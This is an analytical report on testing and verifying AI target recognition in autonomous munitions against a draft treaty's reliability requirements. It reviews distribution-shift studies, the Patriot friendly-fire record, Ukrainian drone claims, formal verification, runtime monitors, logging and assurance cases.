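The 3 September version of 39(c) required adequate reliability, predictability and traceability, but the draft set no numbers. The plan below is therefore a reconstruction of what a state would have needed to show that a weapon met 39(c). The figures are illustrative and apply to the munition that hunts rocket launchers.

| Part of the plan | What it would contain for the munition |
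|---|---|
| Stated use | Launchers on roads in open country, by day, in flights of up to one hour; about 10 launchers per 1,000 vehicles |
| Definition of failure | Attacks on anything else and missed launchers, in separate counts; flights that the munition breaks off, in a third |
| Limits, fixed in advance | False alarms below 0.1% and misses below 5%, both at 95% confidence |
| Random trials | 2,995 different civilian vehicles and 59 launchers with no mistake, or the longer series if the plan allows for mistakes |
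| Conditions | At least 16 combinations of light, weather, background, angle and covering, plus a few extra to check the model |
| Hostile trials | A separate team that tries to fool the recogniser, with its results reported separately |
| Simulator | Paired comparisons with real scenes; no credit for conditions that nobody compared |
| Predictability | Crews forecast what the munition will do, and testers count the surprises |
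| Traceability | Investigators reconstruct attacks from the transmitted records alone |
| Validity | One software version and one threshold; new trials after any retraining |

Dividing the 2,995 civilian vehicles among 16 combinations gives about 188 in each. A test with no false alarms would rule out an average false-alarm rate of 0.1% or more across all the combinations, but within any one combination it would rule out only rates of about 1.6% or more. A state that considered dusk especially dangerous would have to add trials at dusk or forbid using the munition at that time.

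With a limit of 0.1%, about one in ten nominations on the road described above would still be wrong, and whether that is adequate cannot be decided by statistics alone. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their users also have to weigh the danger from the enemy. A written plan would at least have recorded that judgement as a number before the results came in.

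Reliability trials alone would not show predictability. One way to test it is to give crews their normal training, show them a scene, ask whether the munition will attack and what else the explosion would hit, and then run the scene. By the same arithmetic as for trucks, 59 scenes without a wrong prediction would put the rate of wrong predictions below 5% for crews with that training. The scenes have to include plenty of borderline objects, because otherwise a crew could get nearly everything right by always answering that the munition will not attack.

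To test traceability, the testers could stage some attacks that go wrong for known reasons. They could lower the threshold before one attack, disturb the guidance in another, and use a truck that the network is known to misclassify in a third. A team that did not see the attacks would get only the records that the munition sent before impact. If the team cannot tell which of the three faults caused each failure, the records are not good enough, even if the munition made no mistakes in the other 2,995 trials.

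## Does AI target recognition hold up outside test conditions?

In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, AI recognisers did well on images like those they were trained on but often did badly when the terrain, viewing angle, weather or camera changed. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% when the vehicles were in different surroundings. Training on images from the place of use recovered much of the lost accuracy. The reliability recommended in subparagraph 39(c) therefore looks attainable for some weapons, if users keep them to conditions the makers have sampled, but nothing published suggests it is attainable for a weapon that may be sent anywhere.

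Very little of this evidence comes from weapons in service, because militaries keep most of their test results secret.

### New ground and new angles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much neural networks rely on the vehicle in such images. Networks correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in an old benchmark with ten kinds of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the ground that remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

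A newer benchmark has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on 19,584 images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on 77,791 from a factory, a city and woodland. It named 96.8% of vehicles correctly on the familiar terrain and 22.8% on the new terrain. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new terrain to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained.

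When the benchmark's makers split the same images at random, so that training and testing both covered all five terrains, Shaya's network reached 90.8%. Near-identical images in the training and test sets may have inflated that figure. Even so, a developer who tests only on a random split could miss nearly all of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar terrain.

Naming one of 40 civilian vehicle types is harder than telling a rocket launcher from a truck, so a munition would probably do better than 22.8%. But the images came from fairly easy conditions. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which describes the benchmark, the aircraft flew without rain and mostly in light wind, and the team kept the vehicles a set distance apart.

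Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30°, and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

In a further test, Shaya gave the network images from the test angle for 30 of the vehicle types but not for the other ten. With a 45° gap, it correctly identified only 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type from the test angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. A munition could have the same fault if its makers had pictures of launchers from above but of farm trucks only from the roadside. The overhead angle alone might then raise a truck's score for "launcher". Shaya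 suggests passing images with a large angle gap to an analyst, but a munition that attacks without an operator cannot do this.

### Harder images or unfamiliar ones

Accuracy can fall outside test conditions because the images are unlike the training data or because they are harder for any system to classify, as when fog hides half a vehicle. More training data can fix the first problem but not always the second.

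Both seem to be at work in *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a study with US military funding and a co-author at West Point. It used simulated aerial images of a city. A detector trained on 1,000 clear-weather images found 62% of the objects in other clear images, and 75% of its detections were correct. The researchers then tested it on three sets of 1,000 images that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. On the worst set, it found 14% of the objects, and 16% of its detections were correct. Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather found about 25% of the objects in that set, compared with more than 60% in the weather they had trained on.

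Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, separated the two causes more cleanly. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained detectors to find vehicles in infrared images from drones. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are false and how exactly it outlines each object, so it is not a percentage of correct decisions.

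The researchers trained the detectors on three collections of images and tested them on two others. The detectors scored 50.8 on a collection with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on one that a drone had filmed from much lower down. When the researchers added real infrared images from those two collections to the training data and repeated the test on the same test images, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity had therefore lowered the first score by about 17 points and the second by about 27.

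A change of camera can be enough to make a detector less accurate. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested detectors on footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras in different positions. On images from the second camera, a detector scored 69.0 if trained on that camera and 45.9 if trained on the first. On images from the first camera, a detector trained on the second scored almost as well as one trained on the first (61.4 against 62.5). An army that fits a new camera to an old munition therefore has to test the munition again.

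### Camouflage

Another TNO team, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), tested a detector on camouflaged vehicles in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle. Averaged over three training runs, its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Scores on camouflaged vehicles ranged from 54.1 to 75.4, depending on the type of camouflage.

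These were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. That may matter more to soldiers than to civilians, because a weapon that confuses the Russian T-90 with the German Leopard 2, both included in the test, could attack its own side. Camouflage may also make vehicles harder to find from a distance or from the air, which this test hardly measured.

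The researchers recovered 13 of the 30 lost points by using an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. Performance on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Overlaying plain black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, recovered about six points. The method works best when developers know roughly what the enemy's camouflage looks like.

The table lists the main experiments. They used different tasks and measures, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. None of them measured the effect of battle damage separately, although burnt-out vehicles are common near a front line.

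| What changed | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, in radar images | 96.8 | 22.8 | % of vehicles named correctly |
| Radar viewing angle, by 45° | 83–89 | 26 | % of vehicles named correctly |
| Place, in infrared images with a similar viewpoint | 67.5 | 50.8 | mAP, with and without local training images |
| Place and flying height, in infrared images | 52.3 | 25.6 | mAP, with and without local training images |
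| Thermal camera (the worse direction) | 69.0 | 45.9 | mAP, with a lenient rule on outlines |
| Weather, in simulated aerial images | 62 | 14–35 | % of objects found |
| Camouflage, in photographs | 86.6 | 56.8 | mAP |

### Missed targets, wrong targets and confidence

Published scores often combine missed targets with wrong ones, and the studies that separate them disagree about which error grows in unfamiliar conditions.

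In the thermal study by Lenhard and colleagues, the main detector missed 12% of drones over water and 68% in urban scenes, while false detections stayed at 1–2% of all its detections. In front of buildings, false detections rose to 11%, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones. Most of its errors were still missed drones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a road-scene experiment with the same pattern. But the clear-weather detector in the simulated city both missed objects and made many false detections, and on the worst set 84% of its detections were wrong. Nobody can therefore assume that a weapon in an unfamiliar scene will miss targets rather than detect false ones.

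A confidence threshold such as 0.9 gives some protection if the recogniser's scores fall when conditions make it less accurate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, warns that scores often stop matching the chance of being right. They can be too high or too low, and the error can differ by type and size of object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found models for satellite images overconfident when the images were severely degraded. One variant roughly halved the mismatch, but its scores were less accurate on clean images. The models' main networks had not been retrained for the task, and retraining might change the result.

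*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that confidence scores from driving detectors became less reliable as visibility got worse. Small, simple detectors kept the most consistent scores, while detectors built on transformers, a newer network design, were among those with larger discrepancies. Shaya describes the wrong answers on the radar images as "confident" but counted the answers without measuring their confidence scores.

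Developers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores after training. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes an experiment in which this improved the scores in fog, although the detector still located objects less well. That could help civilians, because a munition with accurate low scores would pass over more vehicles. However, the developers had tuned the scores on images from the training conditions, so the improvement was not guaranteed in other weather. All of this evidence on confidence comes from civilian images.

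### What newer models change

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The 3,316 frames showed people and military and civilian vehicles, some small or partly hidden. The best version of a family from 2020 scored 23.6 on average precision, and the best transformer scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

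Those scores make the technology look worse than it is. None of the models had trained on the military footage, and some lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the outline, which hardly matters in an attack. The paper, co-written by employees of the arms makers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, concludes that armies still need military training images and should invest in collecting them. Those companies may profit from that advice, but the infrared experiments also support it.

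Extra training on one kind of image can also make a model worse at recognizing targets in another. After training on civilian drone footage, one transformer's score on images from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9.

Lenhard and colleagues compared how much newer models and different training data affect performance. Seven models trained on the same images scored between 65 and 76 on one test, while a single model scored between 13 and 75 on that test, depending on which of five image sets it was trained on. In Shaya's radar test, a large model already trained on about 180,000 radar images correctly identified 16.8% of vehicles on new terrain, no better than the ordinary network.

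The more promising gains come from making up for missing data. Eker and colleagues took colour photographs from the new places and used an image generator to turn them into artificial infrared images. Training on these together with greyscale copies raised the two scores from 50.8 to 62.4 and from 25.6 to 40.2, more than half the gain that real infrared images would have given. An army could do something similar, but only where it has photographs of the area before it sends in a weapon.

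*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test on real war footage. A general-purpose model sorted 289 pictures of vehicles, taken from three public videos from Ukraine, by function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It classified 81% of the pictures correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. The model had no special training for the task, though the videos may have been in its general training data. The percentages are rough because there were so few pictures, but a single average would have hidden that the model got most of the pictures from the second video wrong.

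### Where recognition is steadier

The main thermal detector had an mAP of 99.9 for drones over water and 98.6 for drones against the sky, compared with 57.3 for drones in front of buildings. Even over water, it missed 12% of the drones at the confidence threshold the researchers had set, because the threshold discards correct detections with low confidence scores, which mAP still counts.

Ships at sea also have a plain background, which should make them easier to find, but identifying the type of ship may be less reliable. Shaya reports from parallel work on satellite radar that location and size explain much of what image models learn about ships, but a civilian ferry can be as long as a warship and use the same strait. Camouflage and terrain should matter much less to a weapon such as the Harpy, which matches radar signals rather than images. It depends on a complete and current library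 of those signals.

Incoming ballistic missiles are also relatively easy to recognise, because few other things in the sky move like them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft.

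### Patriot in 2003

Patriot finds and tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them. A psychologist who had worked on it since the 1970s wrote in an account published by CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes, and in Iraq its operating procedure was largely automatic. The Defense Science Board reports that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

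Patriot classified one of the two coalition aircraft it shot down as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Three crew members died. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot mistakenly shot down an aircraft in roughly one of every 20,500. Ruling out such an error rate in testing would take more than 60,000 flights without a mistake. The Board estimated that there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, but the automatic procedure was suited to heavy missile attacks. Patriot's record against missiles therefore gave little idea of how it would behave among so many friendly aircraft.

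A friendly aircraft is supposed to identify itself by answering a coded radio query, but the Board found that this system performed very poorly. The Board said many training exercises had already shown the weakness, and it remained puzzled why nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The military had the test results but did not act on them, which is a practical reason to recommend reliability as well as testing.

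Patriot is an old system that classifies radar tracks, so its failures are not evidence about how often a neural network misreads images. The Board also blamed poor communication between air-defence systems, which left batteries "very much alone". It often lacked the data to establish exact causes. For Patriot itself, it mainly recommended more control by operators. People had made a similar mistake in the same campaign, when a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system.

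### What militaries have published

The full version of the Board's report is classified, and only members of the research consortium can use the footage from France and Norway. Official statements about AI recognition rarely include error rates. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental program that looked for a surface-to-air missile. The program worked well in perfect conditions but performed very poorly in a new context.

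Official reviewers have mostly written about the state of testing. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the US Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without much better ways to test it. In its fiscal year 2024 report, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, said it was still preparing its policy for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and expected to publish it by early fiscal 2025.

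Secrecy could hide better or worse results. A military with millions of its own images of enemy vehicles may do far better than researchers with 360 photographs, since suitable training data made the largest difference in the open experiments. It may also have recorded failures that no outsider knows about. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot check either possibility and have to trust a government's assurance that its weapon is reliable.

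### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most quoted figures from combat concern small explosive drones in Ukraine. Nearly all come from people with a stake in the answer.

| Claim | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Manually flown drones hit 30–50% of the time (2024) | An unnamed Ukrainian official | The official was also predicting a move to AI drones |
| AI-equipped drones hit 80% of the time (2025) | Developers | They sell or promote the drones |
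| AI-assisted drones are three or four times as likely to hit (2025) | A press report on Ukraine's plans | The figure supports a plan for about a million drones |
| AI-equipped drones give mixed results (2025) | The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit | The unit needs drones that work |

The official spoke to Reuters, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* summarises the Reuters report. Euromaidan Press (2025) relays the developers' claim and the commander's reply from a *Forbes* article, and adds that human pilots remain superior. The claim of three or four times the hit rate comes from Breaking Defense (2025).

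These numbers are inconsistent. Tripling a 30% hit rate gives 90%, which is more than the developers claimed, and tripling 50% gives 150%, which is impossible. The sources must have been referring to different drones, pilots or definitions of a hit.

Jamming could explain most of the advantage. Euromaidan Press reports that it brings down at least half of these drones before they reach the target. Suppose that a pilot and an AI system both hit 80% of the time without jamming, and that jamming stops half of the piloted drones but none of the AI-guided ones. The pilot's overall hit rate would be 40% and the AI's 80%, although neither aims better. Resistance to jamming is a real military benefit, but it is unrelated to how well the AI recognises targets.

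In most of these drones, the software doesn't choose the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, lists the software's functions as automatic tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the last stage of flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, says Russia's Tyuvik drones strike on their own after an operator chooses the target. If the operator picks the wrong truck and the drone reaches it, the strike still counts as a hit. Many such drones would fall outside the Geneva text's description of an autonomous weapon.

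AI guidance spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war in Ukraine. One longer-range type, the Hornet, has partial AI guidance that lets it select a target independently, even without a connection, says George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana. France 24's journalists examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian units had posted the videos, and units seldom post their mistakes, so the videos show that the drone can reach and hit vehicles but not how often it hits the wrong one.

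A Russian security source gave the state agency Tass a different account, which Janes, a defence publisher, repeats. The source said that most of Ukraine's long-range drones fly along pre-programmed routes and that people still control some of those sent against valuable targets. Neither side has published a count of wrong targets. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) quotes an interview in which Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said AI is in use "virtually everywhere" but "can make mistakes".

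A fair comparison with human error would give pilots and software the same scenes, including civilian vehicles, and count wrong attacks and missed targets separately. The hit rates from Ukraine are not based on matched scenes and do not separate the two kinds of error, so they do not show whether a recogniser that is right 81% of the time on one video and 45% on another is worse than a tired soldier watching the same footage on a small screen.

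## What besides testing could verify such a system and keep it verified?

No existing method can prove that a recogniser tells rocket launchers from farm trucks. Engineers can prove narrower things about it, confine its use to places and times where its mistakes do little harm, make the system abort an attack when an image is unfamiliar, and keep records that show afterwards what went wrong. Limits on place and time are the most dependable because they still work when the recogniser fails.

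| Method | What it supports | Use with large present-day models |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Reliability and predictability, for tiny changes to an image | Works on some large networks |
| Operating limits | Predictability of effects | Does not depend on the model |
| Runtime monitors | Reliability, and some predictability | Practical |
| Version control and retesting | All four properties, by keeping the evidence current | Practical, but every retest takes time |
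| Logging | Traceability | Practical where a radio link works |
| Explanation methods | Part of explainability | Practical, but easy to misread |
| Assurance cases | The overall judgement, by connecting the evidence | Does not depend on the model |

### Proofs about neural networks

A test covers the images somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every image in a defined range. Suppose the munition's network gives a photograph *x* of a farm truck a score of 0.30, well below the attack threshold of 0.9. A verification program can try to prove that

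*f*(*x*′) < 0.9 for every image *x*′ in which no colour value differs from *x* by more than ε.

Here *f* is the network's score. Researchers often set ε at 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

The program replaces each colour value with a range and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could produce. If the upper end of the final range is below 0.9, the proof is complete. The calculated upper end is often too high because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if two parts of the network always hold the same number between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other gives 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The program then splits the problem into cases, according to whether particular units are on or off. Thirty undecided units can produce over a billion combinations, so the program may run out of time.

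*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of these programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for a network with 138 million weights, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a small object detector that reads 52-by-52-pixel images. Each of those properties required at least one of the detector's boxes to keep finding the object, which guards against missed targets. To protect a truck from being mistaken for a launcher, a program would have to prove that the detector labels none of its 845 boxes as a launcher.

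Other results were less encouraging. For three compact networks that read traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found a misleading image in 36 of 45 cases and proved nothing in the other nine. Two of those networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly. It settled 99 of 100 problems about camera movement, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a munition in flight moves metres between images.

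Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. In the competition report, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and proofs covered 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and proofs covered 35.5%.

The verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once while solving 3,164 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, though its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. Many of the programs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a munition rounds numbers.

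A more basic obstacle is that nobody can write a formula for "rocket launcher", so the programs have to start from images that people have labelled. Their proofs cover only images very close to those. Rain or a load of irrigation pipes changes thousands of colour values by far more than one step, so these proofs offer almost no protection against distribution shift.

Formal verification does better on systems with few inputs. One benchmark uses five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Three programs settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and disproving 47. An army might therefore get more from proving that the munition's flight software never permits an attack outside a set area than from proofs about its recogniser.

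### Limits on place, time and number

A short program can compare the munition's position with a stored boundary and its clock with a deadline, and block any attack outside the boundary or after the deadline. It works the same way regardless of how well the network interprets the camera's images.

If an area contains *n* civilian trucks and the munition has a chance of at most *p* of mistaking each one for a launcher, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *n* × *p*. This holds even if the mistakes come in clusters, provided *p* is right for the trucks in that area. With 20 trucks and a *p* of 0.1%, the chance is at most 2%. If nobody knows *p*, the army can still keep *n* close to zero or launch fewer munitions. Six munitions that destroy themselves when they attack can make at most six wrong attacks. A drone that carries several missiles needs a counter in its software for the same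 kind of guarantee.

A limit on target type is much weaker, because the munition uses the recogniser to enforce it. An order to attack only launchers does not protect a truck that the recogniser has classified as a launcher.

Limits on place also depend on navigation. If jamming leaves the munition's position uncertain by 500 metres, the stored boundary has to lie 500 metres inside the permitted area. Civilians may still drive into the area after launch. Because a launcher just outside the area escapes attack, commanders will want to widen the limits, and good evidence about the recogniser is the main thing that could justify doing so.

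### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor is a second program that checks each image during the flight and blocks an attack if the image differs too much from the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the system can then switch to a safe fallback or alert a user. A munition without a radio link can only use the fallback, which might be to fly on or to come down in an empty field that the crew chose beforehand.

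One common design stores the network's internal values for its training images and rejects a new image if its values are too far from the nearest stored ones. Another uses a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Both are practical for large recognisers.

Suppose the munition passes 1,000 civilian trucks, 950 in familiar conditions and 50 in unfamiliar ones. If its recogniser mistakes 0.1% of the familiar group and 10% of the unfamiliar group for launchers, it makes about six mistakes. A monitor that rejects 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones would reduce that to about 1.4 if its failures were unrelated to the recogniser's. But a monitor that uses the recogniser's internal values may fail on the same images, as a second recogniser may. In the worst case, the five unfamiliar trucks that the monitor lets through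 are the five that the recogniser gets wrong, and the total is still about six.

A monitor should work best at detecting broad changes such as fog or a different camera. The truck loaded with pipes is harder to detect, because on a familiar road in good light its image may closely resemble the training images of launchers.

An enemy can also set off the monitor on purpose, for instance by painting launchers in colours absent from the training data. The munition then does not attack the launchers, which is safe for civilians but gives the army a reason to loosen the monitor's limit.

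### Keeping the evidence attached to the right version

Evidence about the munition applies to one combination of network, threshold, monitor, camera and flight software. Under configuration control, the army records which combinations it has approved and prevents the use of any others. A computer can reduce the software files to a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one network weight. The launcher can then block any munition whose fingerprint is not on the approved list.

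Frequent updates make this system harder to maintain. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), describes purchases in which the supplier keeps updating the software, usually through a cloud platform. It cites the defence companies Palantir and Anduril, which told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. An army that needs thousands of fresh encounters for each version will struggle to keep up.

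Testers can avoid some of the work of a full retest by running the old and new versions on the same fresh footage and checking only the civilian trucks that the new version would attack and the old one would not. If these make up a share *d* of all civilian trucks, the new version's false-alarm rate can be no higher than the old rate plus *d*. People then have far fewer images to check, but the upper limit on the rate rises with each update. If the first version has a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and each update could add up to 0.1 percentage points, after five updates testers can only say that the rate is below 0.6%, and they need a full test to bring that limit down again.

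In wartime, delaying an update until it is fully tested may leave an army with a weapon that the enemy has learned to fool. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side adapts. An army could release the new version at once but restrict it to areas with hardly any civilian traffic until the trials are complete.

A weapon needs retesting even if nobody updates it, since the traffic may change while it sits in storage. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, calls for revalidation at intervals and after particular events. An expiry date on each approval would be a simple way to enforce this.

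### A record that survives the explosion

Much of the record can stay on the ground. Before launch, the launcher's computer can store the munition's fingerprint, threshold and operating limits, with the name of whoever set them. The rest of the record has to leave the munition before impact.

| Record | How it survives | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings, area and deadline | Stored at the launcher | Establish what the crew told the munition to do |
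| Image of the target, score, monitor's result, position, time | Radio message before the dive | Repeat the classification |
| Scores for vehicles it passed over | Short radio summaries | Estimate how often it comes close to a mistake |
| Position and steering during the dive | Radio, for as long as the link lasts | Separate a guidance fault from a recognition fault |

The most important message can be small enough to send over a slow link. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels takes up 40,000 bytes, which ordinary compression might reduce to about 4,000. With another 300 bytes for the scores and position, the message would take under four seconds to send at 9,600 bits per second. Live video would need hundreds of times that capacity.

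With the image and an archived copy of the software, investigators can run the classification again. If the network again scores the truck at 0.96, they have found a recognition error they can study. If the score is 0.40, they should suspect a hardware fault, a different software version or a false record. They still cannot learn what was outside the picture, who was in the truck or what the commander knew about the area.

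Radio is the weak point because a transmission may reveal the munition's position and an enemy can jam the signal. The army could forbid the munition to attack until someone has confirmed receipt of the record, but jamming would then prevent the attack. Resistance to jamming is a main attraction of autonomy, so the record is most likely to get lost where autonomy is most useful. A second drone that watches from a distance and returns home could keep a separate record, at extra cost.

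Militaries have to decide all this early. Goussac and Boulanin warn that responsible-use measures may be difficult to retrofit if the buyer left them out of the original requirements. For example, adding a transmitter to thousands of finished munitions would be expensive.

### Explaining a single classification

One way to explain a score is to alter the image and measure how the score changes. Investigators can divide the picture of the pipe truck into 100 squares, cover one square at a time and run the network on each version. If covering the pipes lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.40 and covering anything else makes little difference, the pipes contributed heavily to the score. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel and display the result as a heat map.

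The test with covered squares gives evidence about this network and this photograph, but it is easy to misread. If either the pipes or the shape of the cab is enough for a high score, covering just one of them barely changes the score, so neither appears to matter. The score may also fall simply because grey squares may never have appeared in the network's training data.

A heat map also does not show what rule the network follows. It can highlight a truck's pipes without showing whether the network responds to their length, their parallel edges or their shadow. To find out, engineers have to test a guess on many other trucks. In one radar experiment, a network still identified most vehicles after the researcher had blanked them out. That result is stronger evidence than any single map because it covered a whole set of images.

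Kapusta and colleagues suggest that explanations can help users avoid some accidents. This works when a system advises a person, who can see that the software relied on the pipes and reject its advice. Nobody looks at an explanation before an autonomous munition strikes, so explanations can help only the engineers who improve the munition and the people who investigate afterwards.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

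An assurance case consists of a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step of the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of a closely related document, the safety case, to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It describes a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system leaves service.

The top-level claim in Kapusta and colleagues' case is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" while it operates within its defined scope. They accept that some risk always remains. They argue for a single case because separate teams can each approve a system and still overlook a danger. For example, security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither notices that a printed patch in front of the camera could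 make the robot move dangerously.

The University of York's method for machine learning, AMLAS, supplies standard patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for fields such as healthcare and cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the method's six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence.

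A short case for the munition could use the same six stages. Its top claim might be that, during daytime flights of up to an hour, the munition attacks rocket launchers on listed roads in open country and mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 civilian trucks there for a launcher.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The army knows how a recognition error leads to harm | System description, list of hazards, operating limits | Could a guidance fault cause the same harm? |
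| Requirements | The permitted error rates are low enough for this use | Traffic counts and a signed decision | What if traffic increases after launch? |
| Data | The images cover the vehicles and conditions on these roads | An inventory of images, with known gaps | Are there any trucks carrying pipes? |
| Training | The network relies on the vehicle and not the ground | Training records, tests with the vehicle blanked out | Does it rely on one detail of the vehicle? |
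| Verification | This version meets the required rates | Trials by a separate team, proofs for small changes | Has anyone tried to fool it? |
| Deployment | Every fielded munition runs this version and breaks off when it should | Fingerprint checks, monitor tests, flight records | Has anyone changed the camera? |

The idea for the last column comes from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which calls reasons why an argument might be wrong "defeaters". The templates' developers collected defeaters in workshops with participants from the British defence ministry. Collecting them matters because a team that writes a case for its own product tends to gather evidence in its favour.

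A gap in one row should change the top claim. If the inventory contains no images from dusk, both the claim and the munition's operating limits have to exclude dusk. An assurance case makes missing trials harder to overlook, though it cannot make up for them. It also gives a definite meaning to "adequately reliable", the phrase in the last draft of subparagraph 39(c), because someone has to sign the row on requirements.

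### Who checks

The developer can check more than anyone else because it has the weights, the training images and the engineers, but it also wants to sell the weapon. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances. They need either their own experts or outside evaluators they trust.

Some militaries are building that capacity. In November 2025 Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena", developed with the company Advai, which compares models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry's policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, leaves the final judgement on whether the evidence is adequate to the ministry's own officials who are responsible for the risk. Military testers can see secret data and know how soldiers will use a weapon, but they may work for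 the same leaders who want it in service quickly.

Ukraine has moved purchasing much closer to the front. Units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace run by the state initiative Brave1. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works. A unit at the front can soon tell whether a drone reaches its target, but it would struggle to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

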